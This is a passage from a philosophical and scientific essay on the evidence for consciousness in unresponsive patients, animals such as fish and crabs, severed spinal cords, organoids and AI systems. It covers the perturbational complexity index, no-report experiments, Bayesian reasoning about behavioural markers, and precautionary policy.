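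Official guidelines differed on whether to test for hidden command-following. American guidelines from 2018 and European ones from 2020 supported using scans and EEG to look for it, but the Royal College of Physicians in London wanted further research before doctors used these methods routinely. Few hospitals have the necessary equipment and trained staff. Where testing is possible, the case for it seems strong, since a positive result could affect decisions about treatment or life support and a negative one should change little, provided that nobody treats it as proof that the patient is unconscious.

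### A test that requires no cooperation

Marcello Massimini, Giulio Tononi and others have developed a measure that does not require the patient to understand or do anything. It starts from the idea that consciousness depends on many parts of the brain affecting one another while each does something different. If so, a conscious brain should respond to a disturbance in a way that is both widespread and varied. Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, turned this into a number called the perturbational complexity index. They calculate it as follows:

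1. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a brief pulse through the skull and excites a patch of cortex. The researchers repeat this 150 times or more.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response over the next 300 milliseconds, and the researchers average the recordings to remove unrelated activity.
3. They estimate which parts of the cortex produced the response, and when.
4. They make a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment. A cell contains 1 if the pulse caused significant activity there and then, and 0 if it didn't.
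5. They compress the table with a method like the one that shrinks computer files, which stores a repeated pattern only once. The more varied the table, the less it shrinks.
6. They divide the result by what a random table with the same share of 1s would give.

*Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* gives a formula that amounts to

$$\text{PCI}=\frac{c\,\log_2 L}{L\,H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

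where *L* is the number of cells in the table, *c* is the number of distinct patterns that the compression finds, and *p* is the share of cells containing 1.

One volunteer's results show why measuring how far the response spreads is not enough. While the volunteer was awake, the pulse set off a chain of different responses across the cortex, and the index was 0.51. In deep sleep, the same pulse caused only a brief local response, and the index was 0.21. A stronger pulse in deep sleep spread across much of the cortex, but the regions responded in much the same way, so the table compressed easily and the index rose only to 0.23.

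Casali and colleagues obtained these values from 52 people:

| State | People | Range of the index |
|---|---|---|
| Awake and healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Lightly sedated with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Unresponsive under one of three anaesthetics | 18 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Locked-in | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Recovered from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Minimally conscious | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
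| Vegetative | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |

The sleeping and anaesthetised volunteers also appear in the first row because the team tested them awake as well. The team also measured a volunteer in REM sleep, who had an index of 0.46 and described a dream on waking. The index can therefore be high in someone who is having experiences but is cut off from their surroundings.

The labels in this first study were imperfect because the team counted anaesthetised volunteers as unconscious if they did not respond to prodding or shaking. *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016) used a better comparison group of 150 healthy and brain-injured people who could report whether they had been conscious. Their states ranged from wakefulness through dreamlike states to unconsciousness. The researchers chose the cutoff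 that best separated conscious from unconscious cases, and it sorted every case correctly.

A perfect score is weaker evidence that a test is accurate when researchers choose the cutoff to fit the same people they score. Even a cutoff chosen beforehand that made no mistakes in 150 people could have a true error rate of about 2 per cent, and a fitted cutoff may do worse on new people.

People who say they experienced nothing may have had experiences and forgotten them. But if many of the supposedly unconscious people had forgotten rich experiences, and those experiences came with complex brain activity, some of their index values should have been above the cutoff, and none was. Either such experiences were rare in this group or the index does not detect them.

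#### Results in patients

Casarotto and colleagues then applied their cutoff to 81 patients who couldn't communicate. Thirty-six of the 38 minimally conscious patients (94.7 per cent) scored above it, as did 9 of the 43 vegetative patients.

If minimally conscious patients really are conscious, the index misses only about one conscious patient in 20, so a low value is strong evidence against consciousness, whereas failing to imagine tennis is hardly any evidence against it. But doctors judged these patients to be conscious from eye movements and other behaviour, and no patient's report confirmed it, so the 94.7 per cent measures agreement between two markers. The figure also comes from patients who still show some behaviour, and the index might miss more of the conscious patients who show none.

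The nine vegetative patients with high values may have experiences they cannot express, or the index may give misleadingly high values in some damaged brains. Their share, 21 per cent, is close to the 20 per cent of vegetative and comatose patients who followed commands in the 2024 study. This is encouraging but may be a coincidence, since the studies tested different people. A better check would give both tests to the same patients. If the index is accurate, those who follow commands should nearly always have high values, though some patients with high values might be unable to follow commands.

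Doctors could also question patients who later recover. A clear memory of a bedside conversation would confirm that the patient had been conscious, but a patient who remembers nothing may still have been conscious, because brain injuries often damage memory.

The index can be misleadingly low if the pulse lands on damaged cortex. Researchers avoid this by using scans to aim the coil, and according to *Thermodynamics of consciousness*, they usually stimulate several places and keep the highest value. Each extra place makes them less likely to miss a conscious patient, but more likely to get a high value from an unconscious one by chance. The cutoff should therefore come from people tested at the same number of places.

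### Reading experience from eye movements

Experiments on healthy people can help show whether a measure tracks experience or reporting. Many use binocular rivalry, which occurs when each eye is shown a different picture. With a face in front of one eye and a house in front of the other, a person usually sees only the face for a few seconds, then only the house, and so on, even though the pictures stay the same.

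In *Binocular Rivalry: Frontal Activity Relates to Introspection and Action but Not to Perception* (2014), Stefan Frässle and colleagues showed volunteers stripes that moved left in front of one eye and right in front of the other. When people see moving stripes, their eyes slowly follow them and then jump back. The researchers first asked volunteers to report which direction they saw, and confirmed that the slow eye movements matched the reports. They then stopped asking and used the eye movements alone to infer when the experience changed. *The No-Report Paradigm*, a review of such work, explains that earlier experiments with reports had linked these changes to activity in the prefrontal cortex. *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* describes a near-total drop in this frontal activity when the volunteers only watched.

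If the frontal activity mainly reflects reporting, a patient without it could still see. A doctor who used it as a test of experience would overlook that patient.

Researchers have to check the eye movements under the same conditions in which they plan to use them. *Optokinetic nystagmus reflects perceptual directions in the onset binocular rivalry* reports that the movements also match what people with Parkinson's disease see. But in the same paper, when one eye is shown stripes moving sideways and the other is shown stripes moving up or down, people see only one of the two directions while their eyes move diagonally. Someone relying on the eye movements would wrongly infer that people saw diagonal motion.

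Even when the method works, it shows which of two things a person sees only if we assume that the person sees something. We would need further evidence to show that an unresponsive patient whose eyes followed the stripes had any visual experience.

Finding "face" activity in a patient's brain would also not be enough to conclude that the patient sees a face. According to *A new no-report paradigm*, cells that respond to faces carry information about both the picture a subject consciously sees and the one suppressed by binocular rivalry.

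#### The bored monkey

Block objects that people keep thinking when they stop reporting. Later experiments recorded directly from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys watching moving stripes without any task, and the activity reflected which way the monkeys saw the stripes move. Block replies that a monkey with nothing else to do for hours may well think about the stripes going up and then down, so the electrodes may be picking up these thoughts rather than the visual experience. Block has since defended the same explanation against newer recordings of this kind.

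He therefore wants experiments in which people's experience changes but their thoughts do not change with it. He finds one in work by Jan Brascamp and colleagues, who showed each eye a different set of moving dots. All the dots changed direction about three times a second. When the two sets had different colours, volunteers easily noticed each switch from one eye's dots to the other's. When the colours matched, the switches were lost among the constant changes of direction, and volunteers detected them no better than chance. Brain scans showed prefrontal activity linked to the switches only when the colours differed.

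Block infers that the experience changed in both cases and that the prefrontal activity came from noticing the change. To show that volunteers saw one set at a time, the team gave the two sets different numbers of dots. Their estimates of how crowded the dots looked tended to match one eye's set rather than a blend of the two.

Phillips and Morales, in *The Fundamental Problem with No-Cognition Paradigms*, reject this approach. An obvious difficulty is that researchers normally learn that an experience has changed because somebody notices. Rivalry can also occur between invisible pictures, as Block himself says, so a switch in the visual system need not be a switch in experience. The estimates of crowding help, but they came from a separate experiment in which volunteers had to judge the dots. Block also concedes that scans might miss subtle prefrontal activity that electrodes would detect.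 The experiment gives his view some support but does not rule out a role for the prefrontal cortex.

### What if experience requires self-consciousness?

A patient who passes the tennis test probably has experiences, even if experience requires self-consciousness. The patient has to distinguish imagining tennis from playing it, which seems to require at least a simple concept of a mental state. The patient who answered questions about his father also had to understand that "your father" meant his own, so he was thinking about himself as himself. Patients who only try to move a hand or pick out a sound provide less evidence of self-consciousness, because they need to understand the task but perhaps not to think about their own minds.

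Failing these tests would be stronger evidence that a patient has no experience if experience required the ability to reflect, because a patient who can't think well enough to do the task might also be unable to reflect. The evidence would still be weak, since most of the patients who obeyed commands at the bedside also failed the tests, and someone who can no longer understand speech can still have some sense of being in pain.

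The complexity index does not test for self-consciousness. Everyone used to set the cutoff could later describe their experience, so they could all represent their own states. If experience requires that ability, a vegetative patient who has lost it but whose cortex still responds in a complex way would score high without experiencing anything. The comparison group could not have revealed this error, because nobody in it had complex activity but lacked the ability. The case of the dreamer who scored 0.46 only partly answers this objection. People seldom reflect on their state while they dream, but they may still represent themselves as seeing and feeling things, and they keep the capacity to reflect when they wake.

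For a first-order theorist, the same high value is better evidence of experience, because the patient needs no ability beyond whatever makes the perception conscious. On the pre-reflective view, the index may detect both self-awareness and experience, because the two always occur together.

The dispute over eye movements depends even more on which theory of consciousness one accepts. Block notes that the kind of experiment he wants would rule out versions of higher-order theory on which a perception becomes conscious through a later thought about it. But a defender of such a theory can say that when volunteers failed to notice a switch and had no thought about it, their experience did not change. On that view, an experiment that removes every such thought also removes the experience.

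## What counts as evidence of experience in systems that have never reported any?

The cutoff for the complexity index was set using people's reports. Fish, crabs and severed spinal cords have never reported anything, so the evidence about them has to come from their behaviour and anatomy. Pflüger's frogs show why behaviour is a risky guide. If an isolated spinal cord can wipe off acid without feeling it, perhaps a whole frog can too.

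### How much one behaviour can show

Suppose a biologist thinks there is an even chance that a certain species of crab has experiences. She then sees it do something that 90 per cent of conscious creatures do. How far this should change her mind depends on how many unconscious systems do the same thing. Let *u* be that proportion, *E* stand for "the crab has experiences" and *B* for "the crab shows the behaviour". Bayes's rule gives

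$$P(E\mid B)=\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times u}$$

Suppose a researcher gives a system a 0.5 probability of being conscious, then sees it show a behaviour that 90 per cent of conscious systems show. If 80 per cent of unconscious systems also show it, the probability rises only to 0.53. If 10 per cent do, it rises to 0.90. The figures are invented, but she would face the same difficulty with real ones, because she needs to know how common the behaviour is among unconscious systems as well as conscious ones.

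Collecting more weak markers of experience helps only modestly. If a behaviour has a probability of 0.9 in systems with experience and 0.8 in systems without it, observing it multiplies the odds of experience by 1.125. Five such behaviours multiply the odds by 1.8, which raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.64. This assumes that each behaviour provides fresh information. If a single reflex circuit produces all five, they provide little more evidence than one would.

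Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, use this kind of reasoning to clear what they call red herrings out of the debate on fish pain. They looked at what four sorts of subject can do that they assume to be unaware:

- plants and single-celled organisms
- spinal cords cut off from the brain
- mammals and birds without a cerebrum
- people who are asleep, anaesthetised or responding to something they say they could not detect

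These subjects approach things and withdraw from them, react with apparent emotion, and learn in several ways. Mason and Lavery conclude that none of this is good evidence of feeling.

Experiments on the spinal cords of rats show that behaviour taken as evidence of experience can occur without experience, but not that it often does. They give us more reason to discount such behaviour in a fish or a frog, which also has a spinal cord. If the cord would produce the movement unaided, we should expect the movement whether or not the rest of the animal feels anything. An octopus has no spinal cord, so the experiments give us less reason to discount its behaviour.

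### Who belongs in the unconscious group?

To estimate *u*, the biologist has to count how many unconscious systems show the behaviour, so she must first decide which systems are unconscious. To decide this, Mason and Lavery openly assume that experience requires a nervous system, that animals with brains need them for experience, and that mammals and birds need the cerebrum in particular. They also assume that people who report no awareness had none, though they admit that self-report is imperfect.

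The last assumption is doubtful for anaesthetised people, since some patients have signalled that they were in pain during an operation and later remembered nothing. The second assumption depends partly on the fact that people still have experiences when nerves outside the brain are damaged. Huxley used this evidence too, but it shows only that the person who talks does not need the spinal cord to have experiences.

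Suppose the biologist lists ten systems that she considers unconscious, and eight show the behaviour. A follower of Lewes insists that seven of those eight feel something. That leaves three unconscious systems, only one of which shows the behaviour, so *u* falls from 80 per cent to 33 per cent. If everything else stays the same, the probability that the crab has experiences rises from 0.53 to 0.73, even though neither of them has made a mistake in arithmetic or overlooked an experiment.

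In *Animal Pain*, Allen (2004) uses learning experiments on rats with severed spinal cords to argue that some "obvious" functions of pain don't require experience. In a note, he asks whether the cord could be conscious and says he will assume it isn't, without any other reason to suspect that it is. That assumption seems fair, since the cord lacks most of what the leading theories connect with experience. But its support comes from those theories, not from the learning experiments.

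### Proposed markers and the severed cord

For someone who accepts that the spinal cord feels nothing, withdrawal is the least useful marker. Even in an intact animal, it can be a poor guide to how much something hurts. Allen describes experiments in which mild shocks made rats slower, for up to ten minutes, to flick their tails away from a painful stimulus. A researcher who measured only the tail flick would conclude that the rats were in less pain, but other measures over the same period, including how soon the rats cried out, showed that they had become more sensitive.

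Many biologists look for signs that an animal is tending a wound, such as rubbing, limping or guarding the injured part. But a frog whose spinal cord has been severed from its brain will still wipe acid off its skin, which is much like rubbing. Tenderness is no better as a marker. After researchers treat a rat's paw with capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, the rat pulls away from touches too light to bother it before, even if its spinal cord has been severed from its brain. Guarding a limb for days while feeding and moving about would demand more of an animal, but these experiments did not test for that.

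Painkillers make fish react less to harmful stimuli, but Mason and Lavery report that painkillers also change the reactions of their unaware subjects. Better evidence comes from animals that give something up for relief. In work by Lynne Sneddon, fish injected with a harmful chemical left an interesting tank for a bare one if the bare tank's water contained a painkiller. Hunger can alter how strongly the unaware subjects react, but that is simpler than choosing between two places with different advantages. A severed spinal cord cannot be tested on such a choice, so it provides no estimate of *u* for this behaviour. A machine could presumably make the choice without feeling anything, so Sneddon's result is moderate evidence at best.

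Another proposed marker is learning to connect two events separated by a gap in time. In an experiment by Robert Clark and Larry Squire that Allen describes, people heard a tone and then felt a puff of air on the eye. When the puff came before the tone had ended, everyone learned to blink in advance, whether or not they had noticed the connection. When the tone stopped half a second or a second before the puff, only some people learned, exactly those who later said they had noticed the order of events. Rabbits can also learn across such a gap.

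This kind of evidence is promising because it ties an ability to what people report. But the people who failed to learn presumably heard the tone and felt the puff as clearly as the others did. They did not know how the two were related, so the test seems to detect noticing a pattern rather than having an experience. Mason and Lavery also list some forms of this learning among the things unaware subjects can do.

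The most ambitious proposal is open-ended associative learning, which Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka call "unlimited". An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of cues and build further associations on those it already has. The spinal cord can do surprisingly sophisticated learning on its own. If a rat has met a signal many times without consequence, it is slow to learn that the signal now predicts a shock. If a strong signal and a faint one arrive together, the rat learns less about the faint one. Psychologists usually explain both effects by attention, but Allen reports them in rats with severed spinal cords.

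Brown, Paul and Birch, in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, point out that the open-ended learning proposal is a hypothesis about a whole package of learning abilities, not a single test. It holds that one mechanism underlies the package and is enough for a minimal form of consciousness. If so, finding one or two of the simpler abilities in a spinal cord does not refute the hypothesis, and finding one or two in a crab does little to establish that crabs are conscious.

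### Fish without a cortex

Bony fish such as trout have nociceptors, the nerve endings that respond to harmful heat, pressure or chemicals. They learn to flee at a signal that precedes harm, and they can avoid for months a place where they were once hooked. Sceptics reply that human pain depends on the neocortex, the layered outer part of the cerebral hemispheres, and that fish have none. Michel, in *Fish and Microchips*, calls this the "no cortex, no cry" argument. Mason and Lavery note that it would also rule out pain in birds, whose brains have no layered cortex, and in reptiles, whose cortex has three layers instead of our six.

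The most popular answer is that a different structure could do the cortex's job. Birds need feathers to fly, but bats fly without them, and a fish might likewise feel pain without a cortex. Michel objects that the same answer could be used to defend every other candidate. Pflüger's frogs have no brain, but perhaps their spinal cords produce pain in some undiscovered way. A single-celled paramecium backs away from acid, so perhaps it feels pain in yet another way.

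Someone who wants to include fish and leave out headless frogs could say that pain requires a brain, though not a cortex. Michel thinks nobody can justify such a rule without going round in a circle:

1. To test whether every conscious thing has a brain, we must examine things without brains and find out whether any of them is conscious.
2. We have no way to find that out unless we already know what consciousness requires.
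3. So the rule merely restates what its supporters believed about frogs and fish.

He adds that those who argue that fish feel pain have the same problem with their own premise. To show that pain can arise in very different brains, they would need an example of such a brain that feels pain, and the dispute is about whether one exists. He concludes that we should stay agnostic about fish unless we discover that they meet some condition sufficient for consciousness.

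Michel is right that experiments cannot prove that a brain is necessary for experience, but they cannot prove most general claims about experience, including the claim that other people have it. Evidence can still make such claims more probable. In people who can report their experience, it occurs with brain activity that also supports remembering, choosing and learning about places. Fish do all these things to some extent, and a severed spinal cord does much less, which is some reason to think that feeling is more likely in a trout than in a severed cord. How strong this reason is depends on whether experience requires a particular kind of nervous tissue or only what the tissue does, a question that Huxley and Lewes left open.

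Michel thinks the debate is hard to settle because scientists define nociception by what it does and pain by how it feels. Nobody has yet found a function that only felt pain can perform. If someone did, researchers could look for it in trout and in headless frogs, and might find it in only one of them.

Most researchers seem to find this question difficult. In 2016, the neuroscientist Brian Key published a paper arguing that fish do not feel pain, and by Mason and Lavery's count, 83 per cent of the 43 responses took no firm position. Duran-Le Peuch observes that scientists draw opposite conclusions from the same findings because they have never agreed on what would count as proof.

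### Choosing markers by theory, likeness or clustering

One way to choose markers is to develop a theory of human consciousness and apply it to other animals. Birch (2020) argues in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* that this approach faces a dilemma. Global workspace theory is well supported by evidence from people who can describe what they see, but those people have the complete human broadcasting system. The theory does not specify how much of this system a creature could lack and still be conscious. If consciousness requires the complete system, no other animal is conscious, but if any sort of broadcasting is enough, even very simple robots are.

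A less demanding theory covers more animals but has weaker evidence. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argues that the midbrain can support experience without a cortex, which would include fish and, on some versions, insects. He relied heavily on evidence from children with hydranencephaly, who are born with little or no cortex. He interviewed their carers and analysed thousands of their carers' emails. Some of the children turned towards sounds and seemed to recognise their siblings. But the amount of remaining cortex varies from child to child, and Merker also has to explain why blindsight occurs in people whose midbrain is intact. The children cannot say what they experience, so his evidence depends on their behaviour, and the purpose of using a theory was to avoid relying on behaviour.

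Michael Tye argues from similarity, without relying on a theory of consciousness. If pain makes people behave in a certain way, and an animal behaves that way for the same reason, he thinks we may infer that it feels pain unless we have a specific reason not to. Birch replies that severed rat spinal cords learn to avoid shocks, and so does a nematode worm a millimetre long with 302 nerve cells. Tye could say that their anatomy is a reason not to infer pain, but he would then need to explain why a fish's anatomy isn't.

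Likeness also depends on which features we compare. In 1998 the philosopher Gary Varner tabulated six conditions relevant to pain for seven groups of animals. Allen admires the effort but notes that the table listed reptiles and amphibians as definitely lacking nociceptors, which researchers later found in frogs. It is also unclear how much each condition should count. Allen criticises a policy of the US Department of Agriculture, which classed a procedure as painful if it would be expected to hurt a human. A floor at 45°C would hurt our bare feet but perhaps not those of a desert kangaroo rat. A very loud ultrasonic tone might hurt a dog but be inaudible to a person nearby.

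In 2024 Tim Bayne and colleagues proposed a third approach, the iterative natural kind strategy. Researchers begin with every test that seems at all plausible and see which results tend to occur together. They then improve or drop the tests that don't fit, and repeat. Doctors have often identified diseases this way, by noticing that certain symptoms occur together long before anyone knew the cause.

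Bayne and colleagues would start testing for consciousness in the groups closest to healthy adults. Brown and colleagues question what "closest" means, since it is unclear whether a coma patient or an octopus is more like us in the relevant way. They would include animals from the start, because scientists can give the same animal many tests and compare species and ages. Their tests cover particular forms of learning, decisions that weigh feelings against other information, signs of imagining or planning, behaviour that resembles a report, and dreamlike sleep.

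Birch's version of this approach starts from the modest hypothesis that conscious perception of a stimulus makes a cluster of abilities easier than unconscious perception does. To test this in bees, researchers could use masking, as they have with babies. They would identify abilities that people lose when a mask hides the stimulus, then check whether a mask makes bees lose the same abilities together.

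This method avoids part of the circularity by comparing each bee with itself. Researchers must still assume that people do not experience what they say they did not see, but they need not assume that some other species is unconscious. The main weakness is that masking also weakens the signal, so a bee with no experiences might still lose several abilities together when the signal became too faint for its brain to use.

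Results that reverse direction are harder to explain by signal strength alone. In 2021 Moshe Ben-Haim and colleagues trained macaques and people with a cue that appeared on one side of a screen just before a target appeared on the other. When the cue was easy to see, both species learned to look to the opposite side. When it was too brief for people to notice, both species looked towards the cue instead. A weaker signal should have weakened the habit of looking away, not reversed it. This is some of the best behavioural evidence that monkeys perceive some things consciously and others unconsciously, though they could instead have two unconscious ways of handling a cue.

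Training an animal to answer questions does not solve the problem either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Animal Consciousness* describes crows that learned to signal what they had seen by moving their heads in or out of a beam of light. The design separated the brain activity behind seeing from the activity that prepares a movement. Crump and Birch (2022), in *Animal Consciousness*, point out that this brain activity is evidence about the crows' consciousness only if the head movement reports an experience, rather than being just a trained response to a signal. Sperry and Gazzaniga's patients, who pointed with their left hands, differed from the crows because they had learned what pointing meant long before the experiment.

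### Organoids and artificial systems

Organoids are small clumps of brain tissue grown from human stem cells. Bayne, Seth and Massimini discussed them as possible islands of awareness. Most have no senses or muscles and so produce no behaviour to interpret. Researchers must therefore rely on measures such as the complexity index, whose cutoff comes from whole human brains. Brown and colleagues complain that Bayne's 2024 paper treated this index as potentially suitable for artificial intelligence and xenobots (tiny moving clusters of living frog cells) but not for birds. Their complaint seems fair, since a bird's brain is far more like ours than a cluster of frog skin cells is.

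Researchers usually look for evidence of experience in artificial systems by examining how they work. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues derived a list of indicators from leading scientific theories of consciousness and checked existing systems against it. One indicator, drawn from global workspace theory, is a limited store of information that the system broadcasts to many specialised parts. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Butlin and others treat such indicators as reasons to be more or less confident that a system is conscious, not as a pass-or-fail test.

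This is Birch's first approach applied to machines, and his dilemma applies too. Most of the indicators also assume that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever the material. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* questions that assumption and sets out the alternative, biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on features of living brains that a computer may lack. Nobody has an experiment that could decide between the two views, because both predict the same behaviour and reports from humans.

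A language model can be counted among the systems that have never reported an experience, even though it can describe a headache or a sunset as fluently as most people. It learned to do so from human writing, much of it by people describing what they felt. A model with no experiences would therefore produce these descriptions, and a model with experiences might too. The ratio of the probabilities of such descriptions with and without experience is close to one, as it was for the injured man's denial that his spinal cord felt anything. A model's denial of experience is no better as evidence, because its developers can train it to give one.

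Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* describes research that looked inside models for the patterns that normally accompany false statements. The patterns were present when a model denied being conscious and absent when it said that it was. This suggests that training added the denials on top of an underlying tendency to treat "I am conscious" as true. But that tendency could come from human writing, in which the statement is nearly always true, so the result doesn't show that the model has any experiences.

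### Acting without knowing

Huxley's maxim, that we should treat what does not appear as if it did not exist, is a poor guide to whether a spinal cord feels anything, but it is more appealing as a rule for action. Almost anything might conceivably have experiences, and protecting everything on that basis would make it difficult even to grow food. Under the maxim, anyone who wants to restrict other people's conduct must first produce some evidence.

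The trouble is that the maxim treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad, or ignores one of them. The surgeons who operated on newborns without anaesthesia were following something like it. If those babies felt pain, they paid for the mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a creature suffers, *H* the harm if it does, and *C* the cost of protecting it. Protection is worthwhile when

$$pH>C$$

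If the suffering would be ten times as bad as the burden of preventing it, prevention is justified at any probability above 0.1. The biologist should then act the same way whether her figure for the crab is 0.53 or 0.90, although she should be much more confident in the second case.

Mason and Lavery don't think there is strong evidence that fish definitely feel pain, but in their own laboratory they treat fish as though they do. The same precaution can even apply to a severed spinal cord when it adds little burden. Anaesthetists often numb the legs of patients with high spinal injuries anyway, because an incision below the injury can raise blood pressure dangerously.

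But this multiplication can lead to absurd results. If we imagine enough victims or enough pain, even a tiny probability will justify almost any sacrifice. Birch's precautionary approach sets a threshold to prevent this. In 2017 he proposed that the law should protect a whole order of animals, such as the one that includes crabs and lobsters, once sound experiments have found at least one credible indicator of sentience in at least one of its species. He defines sentience as the capacity for feelings such as pain.

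The answer then depends on which indicators are credible. If learning to avoid a shock is one of them, a rat's severed spinal cord meets the standard just as a lobster does. Birch's criticism of Tye suggests that he would choose more demanding indicators, but these would exclude more animals, some of which may suffer. Michel notes that this also makes the burden of proof hard to assign. Those who argue that fish feel pain have to explain why their reasoning doesn't extend to headless frogs, while those who reject fish pain may be risking serious harm to enormous numbers of animals.

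The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which scientists and philosophers launched in April 2024, takes a similar position but sets no formal threshold. It says there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. Where consciousness is a realistic possibility, it calls for considering the risks to the animals' welfare and using the evidence to guide the response. Birch, Chalmers, Seth, Ginsburg and Jablonka signed it.

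The declaration puts no number on "realistic", so two signatories can disagree about whether an insect farm should change anything. A fish farmer and an animal-welfare campaigner could both claim to have considered the risks. The vagueness probably helped it gather signatures, and a declaration can reasonably leave the details to legislators, who have to compare costs anyway.

SelfAwarePatterns' *Consciousness must be adaptive* (2024) raises a deeper objection, that the declaration assumes there is a precise fact about whether a given creature is conscious. The blog suggests that Daniel Dennett would have rejected this assumption. If consciousness has no sharp boundary, the reasoning can still work with small changes, because a borderline case of suffering still gives us some reason to be careful. The reasoning is harder to defend if Carruthers is right that there is no fact at all about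 whether most animals have experiences, because there would then be no probability to estimate. On his view, though, an animal's efforts to get away from us might matter anyway.
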